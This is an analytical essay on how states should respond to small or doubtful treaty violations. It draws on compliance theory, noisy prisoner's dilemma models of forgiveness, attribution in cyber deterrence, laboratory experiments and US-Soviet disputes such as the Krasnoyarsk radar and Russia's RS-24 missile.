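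Those who favour restraint could therefore reply that a government can let individual breaches pass if it keeps a running total and responds to that, much as a cusum test does for plutonium. Schelling instead thought that a country could make loopholes less inviting by sometimes reacting unpredictably to small provocations. That might deter a deliberate violator, but it would also punish some innocent parties at random, which is hard to defend when the evidence is doubtful.

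Salami tactics also require a violator who intends to go further. A poor country may send late reports for ten years because its environment ministry has two employees, and have no plan to do anything worse. Whether unanswered violations usually grow is an empirical question. Chayes and Chayes do mention one suspicious sequence. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the "periphery" of the country, but the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 km from its border, and the United States did not react. The Soviets then built the Krasnoyarsk radar some 700 km from the nearest border, and some observers thought the earlier lack of reaction had contributed to that decision.

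### What silence does to a rule

The radars also raise a legal problem, whatever either side plans. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties' practice in applying a treaty counts in interpreting it if that practice shows that they agree on its meaning. If a state does not object to a radar 400 km inside the border, the other side can more easily argue that both accept 400 km as "periphery". If this happens often enough, the rule may come to allow radars that its drafters meant to ban.

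A government can prevent this just by objecting, even if the objection is only a diplomatic note saying that it reads the rule differently and reserves its rights. Punishing the violator as well adds nothing to the legal effect.

Chayes and Chayes also doubt that a rule loses its force whenever people break it. They observe that the average driver on American motorways goes perhaps ten miles an hour over the speed limit, and that the police seldom stop anyone within that margin. The authorities try to keep speeding within acceptable levels rather than make every driver obey, and Chayes and Chayes think treaty parties should do the same. The analogy is limited because a speeding driver does not study police patrols to gain an advantage over a particular rival, and a treaty between two states has no large group of compliant parties to keep the average down. Anyone who wants to exploit a known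 margin will also treat it as the new limit.

Some exceptions would destroy a rule even though they do little direct harm. In 1989 the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species banned the commercial ivory trade, but the convention let any member exempt itself. If Japan, a major importer, had done so, little of the ban would have been left. The United States and several European countries pressed Japan not to, and it gave way. Chayes and Chayes compare this with the Krasnoyarsk radar, a flagrant breach of the ABM Treaty in a far more sensitive field. In their account, the treaty survived because both sides still kept the basic bargain not to build national missile defences. On this view, the importance of a breach depends on whether the rest of the agreement can continue despite it.

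### Shallow promises are easy to keep

The enforcement school accepts that most states comply with most treaties. Downs and colleagues question what this proves, because governments tend to sign treaties that they expect to be able to keep. They imagine a school board member who wants to cut music budgets. She attends concerts in her own district, where orchestras have cut rehearsals by 75%, and in a district that has not cut them. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

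Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II was shallow by this measure. It required some cuts in launchers and bombers but let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40% and the total number of nuclear weapons by 50–70%. A state has little reason to cheat on a treaty that already allows most of what it wants.

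Deeper treaties create more temptation to cheat. Downs and colleagues give an example of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to deter cheating. Larger cuts need longer suspensions, and even the threat of ending the deal permanently can support a cut of only about 37%. The example leaves out false alarms, which can cause an innocent party to lose the deal as well. Formal models of forgiveness are meant to solve this problem.

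In this model, a penalty must exceed the violator's gain, whatever harm the other side suffered. A small penalty can therefore be enough for a small violation, provided that the penalty is likely. If a violator has an 18% chance of facing any response, as in the earlier illustration of Fred Iklé's argument, the penalty must be more than 5.6 times the gain. If the chance is 90%, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. This favours modest, dependable penalties over the severe ones that governments threaten but rarely carry out.

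The managerial school can point to deep treaties that had no formal enforcement. The first START treaty cut the strategic missiles and bombers it covered by about 30% and their warheads by 40%. Downs and colleagues accept that such agreements exist but question how deep they were, because the Soviet system that would have built the extra weapons was collapsing. This is a fair point, but it makes their theory harder to test, because they can explain away a successful treaty by saying the parties no longer wanted to cheat.

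Both schools cite the same success in controlling oil pollution at sea as evidence. For more than twenty years international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, and captains widely ignored them because nobody could easily check. In 1978 the parties instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to the new rule being easy to monitor. Downs and colleagues add that ports could now detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, because a port has to detect a violation before it can penalise it.

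The schools also disagree less than they seem to. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs says managerial scholars believe that formal enforcement provisions are almost irrelevant. Chayes and Chayes do play down sanctions, but they make an exception for egregious cases.

### The argument at home

Domestic politics distorts the arguments on both sides. Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999), which draws heavily on the nuclear test ban talks, treats disputes over verification as part of a wider dispute over whether to cooperate with a rival at all. Allan Krass's 1985 SIPRI study holds that technology alone cannot settle how much verification is enough. Because no monitoring system removes all doubt, opponents who demand certainty can reject any agreement and present each unexplained fact as proof of cheating, while supporters can find innocent explanations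 even for real breaches.

How leaders respond to a violation doesn't reliably show how serious they think it is. The Reagan administration sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations, as the law required, but never seriously tried to leave the ABM Treaty. Between the wars, according to a historian cited by Downs and colleagues, domestic politics kept Washington from responding effectively to the Japanese naval violations it knew about or suspected. Downs and colleagues also argue that leaders deliberately keep trade penalties low because they expect to break the rules themselves when a domestic industry demands protection, so a low penalty may not mean that they tolerate other countries' mistakes.

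One check on this bias is to ask how a government judges the same conduct by its own side. In the 1970s the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while working on them, although the SALT I agreement banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification. Americans who thought the shelters were a reasonable precaution would have had trouble condemning similar Soviet ones. The two governments eventually settled the matter in SALT II by banning shelters that impeded verification.

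### Four separate choices

People who disagree about whether to "answer" a violation are often talking about different acts. A government can notice a breach and record it, ask about it in private, accuse the state in public, or punish it. The arguments bear on these choices unequally:

| Argument | Notice | Ask in private | Accuse in public | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many breaches have innocent causes | For | For | Against | Against |
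| False accusations do harm | No bearing | Weakly against | Against | Against |
| Evidence can expose its source | No bearing | Sometimes against | Against | Against, if the punisher must justify itself |
| Publicity can invite imitation | No bearing | No bearing | Against, in some cases | Against, if others find out |
| Small steps can add up | For | For | For, if the steps continue | For, if the steps continue |
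| Silence can change a rule | For | For, if the objection is on record | Rarely needed | No bearing |
| Deep treaties need enforcement | For | For, as a first step | Sometimes for | For |

None of the arguments for restraint is a reason to stop keeping track of small violations. A government needs to know about late reports whether it wants to help a struggling ministry or fears salami tactics. The main risk of keeping records is political, because a legislature may demand and publish them.

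Both sides also support asking in private. Chayes and Chayes describe how repeated questions force a state to justify itself, with each answer removing a possible excuse. A state with an innocent explanation has every chance to give it, while a state without one must eventually choose between complying and openly defying the rule, which even powerful states find uncomfortable. But a question can reveal what the questioner knows, as American officials feared when the Soviets asked which missile data the Americans needed.

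The main disagreement is over public accusation and punishment. An accusation can bring in pressure from other countries, which helped with Japan's ivory imports, but it makes a quiet settlement harder and carries most of the risks of error, exposure and imitation. A government can punish privately, by delaying a loan or withholding technology without explaining why, but the punishment has to reach the right target. If one party to a treaty with many members retaliates by breaking the rules itself, it may hurt the members that complied more than the one that didn't.

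Laws can require a government to punish a violator if it accuses one publicly. American laws of the 1970s required sanctions against countries caught developing nuclear weapons, and Carnegie and Carson note that this made publicly acknowledging an ally's programme more consequential. A president who did not want to punish the ally therefore had a reason not to accuse it.

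## What do game theory and experiments say about forgiving under uncertainty?

Game theorists use a simple model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, to study whether to answer a doubtful violation or let it pass. In every round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Under an arms treaty, cooperating means keeping to the limits and defecting means breaking them. If both cooperate, each scores 3 points, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0.

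In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Repeating the game gives them a reason to cooperate, because each can respond to a defection in the next round. The best-known strategy for doing so is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat won two computer tournaments organised by the American political scientist Robert Axelrod, and two players who both use it keep cooperating as long as neither makes a mistake.

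### One false alarm

Game theorists call errors "noise" when they turn a cooperative move into a defection or make it look like one. Suppose countries A and B both play tit-for-tat, and in round 2 B's sensors wrongly report that A has broken the treaty.

| Round | A | B | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Both start by cooperating |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | B gets a false alarm about A |
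| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | B copies the defection it thinks it saw |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | Each copies the other's move in round 3 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | Each copies the other's move in round 4 |
| 6 | Defects | Cooperates | And so on |

Each country now alternates between scoring 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 instead of 3, until one of them makes another error. That error may end the retaliation, if a country mistakes a defection for cooperation. But a country is just as likely to mistake cooperation for a defection, and then both defect in every round until there is another error.

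If two countries both play tit-for-tat and sometimes misread each other's moves, in the long run they cooperate only half the time. Let e be the chance that a country misreads a move, and c the long-run share of moves that are cooperative. A country cooperates after correctly reading a cooperative move or misreading a defection. So c = c(1 − e) + (1 − c)e, and for any e above zero the only solution is c = ½. The average score is 2.25, the same as if both countries had chosen their moves by tossing coins.

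Rarer errors don't change this share, because they lengthen the feuds as much as the periods of cooperation. If countries misread 1% of moves, cooperation lasts 50 rounds on average before an error. If they misread 0.01%, it lasts 5,000 rounds, so a treaty with a few dozen rounds would probably end before the first error. But *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that over a long enough game, even arbitrarily rare errors make tit-for-tat perform drastically worse.

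### Generosity, contrition and patience

Molander's remedy is to add some unconditional generosity. Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but forgives a fixed share of defections at random. With the payoffs above, that share can be as high as one in three without making defection profitable. A player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points at first, scoring 5 instead of 3. If the other player retaliates, the defector loses 3 points in the next round, scoring 0 instead of 3. If the other player forgives a share q of defections, the expected loss is 3(1 − q), which is at least 2 as long as q is no more than ⅓. A player who defects in every round would average 1 + 4q points, which at that rate is still less than the 3 points per round from mutual cooperation.

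A feud between two generous players soon ends, because each retaliation has a one-in-three chance of being the last. On average, an error leads to two retaliations. If errors affect 1% of moves, the players cooperate about 97% of the time. The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached the same rate of forgiveness in 1992 with computer simulations of evolution, in which strategies that scored well became more common. Tit-for-tat helped cooperation spread among defectors, but a generous strategy then replaced it.

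In contrite tit-for-tat, a player who defects by accident accepts the other player's retaliation in the next round and keeps cooperating, so the retaliation stops there. Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared this strategy with generous tit-for-tat using tournaments, simulations and theoretical analysis. They found generous tit-for-tat highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise. When the other players had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better at quickly restoring cooperation.

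Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, which the player who made them can notice. Contrition doesn't help with a false alarm. If B's sensors wrongly report a breach, A doesn't know it has anything to be contrite about and sees B's retaliation as an unprovoked attack. A government whose field commander has misplaced a missile can therefore admit the mistake and accept a modest penalty, but if the accuser's own data are wrong, only the accuser's generosity will prevent a feud.

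A player can also wait for two defections in a row before retaliating, a strategy called tit-for-two-tats. A single error then provokes no retaliation, whoever made it, and neither side needs to know which kind of error it was.

### When the other side knows the rule

Tit-for-two-tats is easy to exploit. A player who knows its rival uses it can defect every other round without facing retaliation. That player alternates between scores of 5 and 3, averaging 4, while the rival averages 1.5. A government that publicly overlooked every isolated breach would give its rivals a similar opportunity.

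Generous tit-for-tat is an equally public rule, but knowing it doesn't help a violator because they cannot tell which defections the other player will forgive. Thomas Schelling's advice to react unpredictably to small provocations follows similar logic. But a government would find it awkward to treat two identical late reports differently because of a random draw.

The injured side can get the same effect without choosing at random if it can vary the size of its response. Full retaliation takes 3 points from the violator in this game, so a response two-thirds as severe takes 2, which is what the violator gained. If both sides always answer with two-thirds of what they have just suffered, a quarrel that begins with an error shrinks by a third at every step and dies out.

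How much a player can safely forgive also depends on what share of defections it detects. The one-in-three limit assumes that it detects all of them. A player that detects 90% can safely forgive about 26% of those it detects, and one that detects only two-thirds cannot safely forgive any. Weak monitoring therefore makes forgiveness riskier, even though it also makes forgiveness more necessary because more of the alarms may be false.

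### Punishing when nobody cheated

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied cartels, groups of firms that restrict their output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others are selling, so a low price might mean that a rival has secretly sold more than its share, or only that demand is weak.

A cartel can police itself with a trigger price. When the market price falls below the trigger, every firm increases its output for a fixed period, which lowers everyone's profits, and then they all go back to restricting it. If the period is long enough, no firm wants to cheat. The firms then know that any low price is the result of weak demand, but they still have to go through with the price war. Otherwise, each firm could sell more and blame weak demand for the low price.

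The prisoner's dilemma can show how much unjust punishment this involves. Suppose a monitor raises a public alarm in 90% of rounds when someone defects and 5% of rounds when nobody does, and that after an alarm both countries defect for a fixed number of rounds. A country that cheats gains 2 points but makes an alarm much more likely, and it loses a little less than 2 points in each round of punishment. The expected loss from cheating is about 1.6 points if punishment lasts one round, which is too little to deter it, and about 3.1 points if punishment lasts two rounds, which is enough. Nobody then cheats, but false alarms keep the countries in punishment about 9% of the time.

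| Alarm if someone cheats | Alarm if nobody cheats | Rounds of punishment needed | Time spent in unjust punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 2 | 9% |
| 30% | 5% | 5 | 20% |
| 10% | 5% | No number is enough | – |
| 81% (two checks must agree) | 0.25% | 2 | 0.5% |

These figures assume that countries care as much about later rounds as about the present one. Worse monitoring makes punishment longer and more frequent, until deterrence fails. The bottom row adds a second, independent check as good as the 90% monitor, and the countries punish only if both checks raise an alarm. This cuts unjust punishment by about 95% and still deters cheating. So Green and Porter's argument doesn't justify punishing on a first alarm when the parties can investigate it.

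When no further check is possible, deterring cheating means punishing some breaches that might be innocent, because forgiving all of them would make cheating safe. This conflicts with the ordinary idea of fairness. The threat is also fragile, because after an alarm both countries would be better off if they agreed to skip the punishment. If they expect to do that every time, the threat deters nobody. Fred Iklé had a similar worry, that an injured government will find reasons not to respond.

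### Several suspects

In a treaty with many parties, a government may know that a violation happened but not who committed it. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modelled this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, with cyberattacks in mind. In one of their examples, from 1998, intruders broke into American military computers through Abu Dhabi while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and Washington sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

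The model has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of whom has an opportunity to attack at any time. An attacker gains from attacking but is harmed if the defender retaliates against it. The defender sees only an imperfect signal, so it may miss an attack, detect one that never happened, or blame the wrong party. It gains from retaliating against the guilty party and loses from retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates only if it is sure enough of a suspect's guilt.

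The defender's confidence about who attacked depends partly on how often it expects each suspect to attack. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender will suspect it more after any attack and the others less. The others then face less retaliation and attack more often too. A government that concentrates on its most aggressive rival can therefore embolden the rest, and some will try to look like that rival. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

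Baliga and colleagues construct an example in which detecting more attacks weakens deterrence. Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. Its monitoring then improves so that it detects all of them, but the newly detected ones appear to come from Saudi Arabia.

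| Who attacked | Iran misses it | It looks Israeli | It looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the improvement, Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, and one that looks Israeli has a 76% chance of being Israeli, just enough for Iran to retaliate. After the improvement, if the attack rates stayed the same, an attack that looks Saudi would have only a 38% chance of being Saudi. Iran therefore stops retaliating against such attacks, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. Some of the additional Saudi attacks look Israeli, so the chance that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli falls to 62%. Iran then stops retaliating against those too, and Israel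 also starts attacking at every opportunity.

In the model, better detection can weaken deterrence when the additional attacks it detects are hard to attribute. It always strengthens deterrence if the defender's ability to identify attackers stays the same, and so does reducing false alarms. A defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting it and blaming the wrong party.

Demanding too much certainty can also backfire. Suppose American analysts learn that some North Korean attacks contain a distinctive piece of code. When they find the code they are certain, but when they don't, they begin to doubt evidence that would previously have been enough. In a numerical version of this example, North Korea then attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter. A monitoring regime could make the same mistake if getting conclusive proof in some cases led it to wait for such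 proof in others.

One solution is for the defender to commit in advance to a retaliation policy. In the model this always reduces attacks, but the best policy does not increase retaliation after every signal. In one example, the defender raises its chance of retaliating after the strongest evidence from a half to three-quarters and stops retaliating after weaker evidence. The policy deters so many attacks that most of the remaining weaker signals are false alarms. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky draw a similar lesson for American policy. They want the country to defend itself aggressively when its information is good, and to accept that it cannot deter or retaliate against every attack.

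In the model, adding a milder weapon to allow a graduated response can weaken deterrence, because a defender who is unsure may choose the milder weapon when they would otherwise have used a stronger one. This matters less for small violations, since the alternative to a mild response is often no response.

Baliga and colleagues also assume that the defender always gains from retaliating against a guilty party, which governments doubt when a breach is small. They leave open whether a defender facing attacks of different sizes should save its deterrence for the largest ones and tolerate constant low-level intrusions.

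### What people do in the laboratory

Theory can show which strategies would work, but not whether people would use them. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports an experiment in which 384 people played a noisy prisoner's dilemma at a Harvard laboratory. Cooperating cost a player 2 units, about 7 cents, and gave the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. Each game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted about eight rounds on average. Players changed partners after each game.

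In the main sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players knew this rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own move. But when they saw a partner defect, they could not tell whether the partner had meant to.

When cooperating gave the partner only 3 units, defecting was the only stable strategy, and players cooperated 32% of the time. With larger benefits, mutual cooperation could be stable, and players cooperated between 49% and 61% of the time. In these sessions, about two-thirds of players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection, compared with only 42% when the computer reversed no moves. Many players said afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an error.

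Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated how many players used each strategy and simulated its earnings against the mix of strategies in that session. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest benefits, with earnings in units per game.

| Strategy | Players, benefit of 3 | Earnings | Players, benefit of 8 | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29% | 3.7 | 23% | 21.0 |
| Defect forever after one defection | 14% | 3.0 | 4% | 24.0 |
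| Tit-for-tat | 19% | 2.4 | 7% | 29.0 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 5% | 1.5 | 20% | 29.7 |
| Defect forever after three rounds with defections | 6% | 1.8 | 11% | 29.2 |
| Always cooperate | 0% | −1.3 | 6% | 28.1 |

When cooperation was worth little, the more patient strategies earned less, and always defecting earned the most. When it was worth a lot, tit-for-two-tats earned the most of any strategy in use, about 40% more than always defecting, but ordinary tit-for-tat came within about 2% of it. Giving up on cooperation for good after one defection earned about a fifth less. The results therefore support returning to cooperation more strongly than they support tolerating any exact number of defections before retaliating.

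Tit-for-two-tats did well partly because almost nobody exploited it. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that a player who defected in the first round and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned 0.2% more when the benefit was 8 units. When the benefit was 4 units, a similar trick would have beaten the best cooperative strategy in use by about 5%. The players didn't discover these tricks in the eleven or so games they played, but a government with years to study a rival's habits might.

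Many players always defected even when this earned them far less. With a benefit of 8 units, 16% of players defected in more than 85% of their rounds. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that such players never learned to do otherwise, because someone who expects everyone to defect, and so never cooperates, gets little evidence that others would cooperate.

In an earlier experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette, which Fudenberg and colleagues describe, players saw only a noisy signal that did not show which of them had defected, as in Green and Porter's cartel, and they mostly reacted to the latest signal alone. A later experiment, published by Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette in 2019, compared accurate information, noisy signals that both players saw, and noisy signals that each player saw privately. People sustained cooperation in all three conditions, and used more lenient strategies when the signals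 were noisy. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt to replicate the Harvard study, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, which Camerer and colleagues carried out successfully in 2016. Success meant a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, so it doesn't confirm every estimate in the table.

### From students to governments

Participants in the Harvard experiment earned $22 on average, including $10 for turning up, and spent 1.3 seconds on a typical decision. A government deciding whether to answer a suspected treaty violation has far more at stake and takes months to consult agencies that may disagree. The extra care could reduce mistakes, but a government also has to worry about looking weak to voters and allies, which an anonymous player does not.

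The players also knew the exact error rate. Governments rarely do, and if they overestimate how often their rivals cheat, they will forgive too little. But the players could not talk to each other. Treaty parties can ask each other what happened, invite inspectors and apologise, so they have better ways to recover from an error.

Forgiveness in these games is safe only because the forgiving player can still respond in later rounds. A treaty may offer only a few chances to respond, and a party that expects the treaty to end soon has less to lose by cheating. With more than two parties, retaliating by breaking the rules can also start new quarrels with those that complied.

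In these experiments, a defection gained a player a few cents, and both players began the next round as strong as before. If one defection could give a country a permanent advantage, as some people fear in a race to build advanced AI, its rival might never get a chance to retaliate. A single small violation cannot give a country that advantage, but a series of them, known as salami tactics, might.

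## How did Washington and Moscow handle doubtful compliance?

Players in the Harvard experiment could not ask a partner why they had defected, but the SALT I agreements of 1972 gave American and Soviet officials a place to ask each other about apparent violations. The agreements were the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Standing Consultative Commission, which first met in Geneva in May 1973, handled questions about both.

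### Two commissioners and no judge

Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. The delegations met at least twice a year, with the commissioners taking turns as chair, and either commissioner could ask for an extra session. The commission could not rule on a complaint or punish anyone. A dispute usually ended when the complaining side accepted an explanation, the accused side changed what it was doing, or both agreed on what a rule meant.

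The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) describes how an American complaint reached Geneva. Intelligence analysts reported something odd, officials from several agencies studied it, and the president decided whether to raise it. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner until 1976, warned that the Soviets could use the discussions to learn what American intelligence could see. But he told the senators he knew of no instance in which protecting sources had stopped the United States from making and defending its case.

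The commission met in private and could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Graybeal valued this privacy because it let officials discuss something ambiguous before outsiders concluded that the Soviets had broken the agreement. He added that the rule did not stop either government from releasing results. The Soviets complained about American press reports before a special session in early 1975. They complained again in March 1978, a month after the State Department published a record of the disputes.

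Later treaties copied the arrangement. The INF Treaty had a Special Verification Commission, START had a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START had a Bilateral Consultative Commission. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) says that most questions raised in these bodies were technical and the parties settled them with an explanation or a change of procedure.

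The later commissions could also use inspections and data exchanges, but only while these continued. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 and had not resumed by 2026. That year, the State Department said that Russia had probably exceeded the treaty's main limits more than once in the previous few years (Schneider 2026, *The INF Treaty and New START*).

### Silos, late demolition and radars

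The State Department updated its 1978 record in July 1979, and the Senate committee printed the new edition. It covers eight American complaints and six Soviet ones.

The United States complained after finding in 1973 that the Soviets were digging silos of an unfamiliar design at their missile fields. The Interim Agreement had banned new launchers after July 1972. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) puts the number at about 150 and says they had the same kind of doors and suspension equipment as launch silos. The Soviets said the silos were hardened control posts for launching missiles from other silos. American intelligence gradually came to agree, and Washington closed the matter in early 1977.

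Another complaint was that the Soviets were late in scrapping old missile launchers. They could have more than 740 launchers on submarines only if they scrapped an older launcher for each extra one, and procedures agreed in the commission gave them four months to do it. In early 1976 they were late with 41 of the 51 launchers due. They admitted this before the Americans could raise it, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until the work was done.

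According to the State Department, the Soviets kept both promises. The columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, wrote in 1979 that they did not finish until October. Graybeal said only that the Soviets eventually got back on schedule. He called the missed deadline the one clear violation he knew of. He thought they had broken the commission's procedures but had not exceeded the limit on working launchers, because they had already disabled the old ones.

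In 1973 and 1974, the United States also saw the Soviets using an anti-aircraft radar to track ballistic missiles in flight. The ABM Treaty banned testing such radars for missile defence. The Soviets replied that the treaty allowed radars to monitor missile tests. The activity stopped shortly after the Americans raised the matter, and neither side ever established its purpose.

Several other disputes ended with one side changing its conduct without admitting fault. In 1977 the Soviets removed a large net from a test silo while maintaining that the rule against concealment did not cover it. The same year, the Americans almost halved the size of the shelters over their missile silos, and in 1979 they stopped using them, also while insisting that they had complied throughout. This is a useful result for a deniable violation because the accuser gets the behaviour it wants and the accused keeps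 its excuse, although the accuser never learns whether the excuse was true.

The Standing Consultative Commission could also clarify a rule that had caused trouble. The ABM Treaty allowed test radars only at agreed test ranges, but in 1972 the Soviets had neither confirmed nor corrected an American list of those ranges. In 1975 they put a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, which was not on the list. The Americans thought the radar had no strategic importance but asked about it to keep the record accurate. The Soviets then confirmed that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan were their only two ranges, and the two governments recorded in the commission what would count as a test range in future.

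### The charge of whitewash

The State Department published its record while the Carter administration was trying to win Senate support for a second treaty, SALT II. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, had just accused the Soviets in *Reader's Digest* of cheating. Time's *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics* (1978) quotes an aide to a sceptical senator who called the record "a real whitewash".

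The critics' best example was the SS-19 missile. The Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but it did not define "heavy". The Americans announced that they would classify any missile significantly bigger than the largest existing light one as heavy, but the Soviets refused to agree. The Soviets then began replacing a missile with a volume of 69 cubic metres with the SS-19, whose volume was about 100 cubic metres.

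A separate rule allowed silo dimensions to grow by up to 15%. The Heritage Foundation calculated that a silo that grew by this much in both depth and diameter would have about 52% more volume (1.15³ = 1.52). The State Department concluded that the SS-19 broke no rule, and the two governments wrote a definition of heavy missiles into SALT II.

The Heritage Foundation thought this legal answer missed the point, because how a rival uses loopholes shows what it wants from a treaty, whether or not it breaks the text. The foundation also feared that the Soviets would treat small lapses in dismantling as a chance to take more.

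The complaint about the SS-19 was fair, but it applied mainly to the people who had drafted the agreement. The commission could not enforce a limit that the Soviets had openly rejected. Graybeal himself told the senators that one side's statements did not bind the other and that the Soviets cared about the letter of an agreement, not its "spirit". The critics had better reason to distrust the record as a measure of success. It covered whether the Soviets had complied, not how much they had gained by going to the edge of the rules, and the officials who wrote it worked for an administration that wanted another treaty.

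Graybeal thought vague wording was sometimes better than precise wording, because exact limits can show a rival how to design around them. He approved of SALT II's vague ban on concealment for this reason and because it protected American intelligence sources. But the vagueness later made it hard to challenge Soviet encryption of missile data.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, shared much of the critics' distrust. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the administration heavily downplayed the commission during its first term, and that public allegations of cheating made useful discussion there harder.

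In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that they could detect approaching missiles but could not track them over the country and guide interceptors to them. The Krasnoyarsk radar was deep inside the Soviet Union and did not face outward.

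The Krasnoyarsk radar's military value was doubtful. Podvig and Woolf say that the Soviets built it for early warning and chose the site for convenience, and that it could not usefully have guided a missile defence. Washington therefore had no military loss to offset. But the breach raised doubts about whether the Soviets would keep their other promises. It was also politically useful, because the Reagan administration had just announced its Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a national missile defence that was itself incompatible with the ABM Treaty.

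Washington raised the Krasnoyarsk radar in the commission in 1983 and accused the Soviets publicly in its 1984 compliance report. Moscow answered that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and offered a definition of the country's "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk. Moscow also made accusations. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* dismisses a Soviet complaint about new American radars in Texas and Georgia, because both were on the edge of the country. Podvig and Woolf find some technical merit in another Soviet complaint, about American radars in Greenland and Britain, but the Soviets never managed to trade it off against the American complaint about Krasnoyarsk.

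In 1987 Moscow let three members of the US Congress visit the radar site. The visitors agreed that the radar would be poor at guiding a missile defence and doubted that it would be much use for tracking satellites, but its location and direction still broke the treaty. Soviet representatives in the commission eventually conceded the point about satellites. Both sides agreed on where the radar stood and which way it faced, so neither had to estimate anything from faint signals, as they did in the dispute over the size of underground nuclear tests. With those facts settled, Moscow had fewer explanations left each time one failed.

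Moscow suggested freezing construction or converting the radar to another use, but Washington insisted that the Soviets dismantle it. According to a document in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, the American delegation to a review of the ABM Treaty was to seek agreement to dismantle this radar and a disputed one at Gomel, and to state the American position on the main disputes without negotiating over them.

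American officials reportedly also warned that they would struggle to conclude START, or win the Senate's consent to it, while the radar stood. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted START and other nuclear reductions. In a September 1989 letter to President George H. W. Bush, he agreed to dismantle the radar.

The commission gave the two sides a place to establish the facts while they disagreed about the implications, though it did not settle the case. Washington also stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout, which kept in force the rules it wanted the Soviets to obey.

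### The red box

Russia's RS-24 missile attracted far less attention, although it was arguably a more serious breach. START barred both sides from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. It also required any new type to differ substantially from existing ones, so that neither side could evade the ban by renaming an old missile.

In the early 2000s Russia was producing only one type of long-range land-based missile, the Topol-M, which carried one warhead. Russia's older missiles with several warheads were wearing out, so the number of warheads it could deliver from land was set to fall steeply. In 2007 it tested a Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24.

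Podvig and Woolf say that this would normally have been a violation, and that it could count as a militarily significant one because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. Both governments understood the problem. The Americans worked with the Russians in START's commission to find a procedure that would satisfy the treaty's text, rather than accusing them of a violation.

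START normally required visible differences between missile types so that inspectors could tell them apart, but the two missiles had none. The parties therefore agreed that Russia would put distinctive markings on the RS-24's launcher and attach a red box to the front of the missile's container. The box let inspectors recognise an RS-24 but did not make it a different type of missile, so Russia still got what the rule was meant to prevent.

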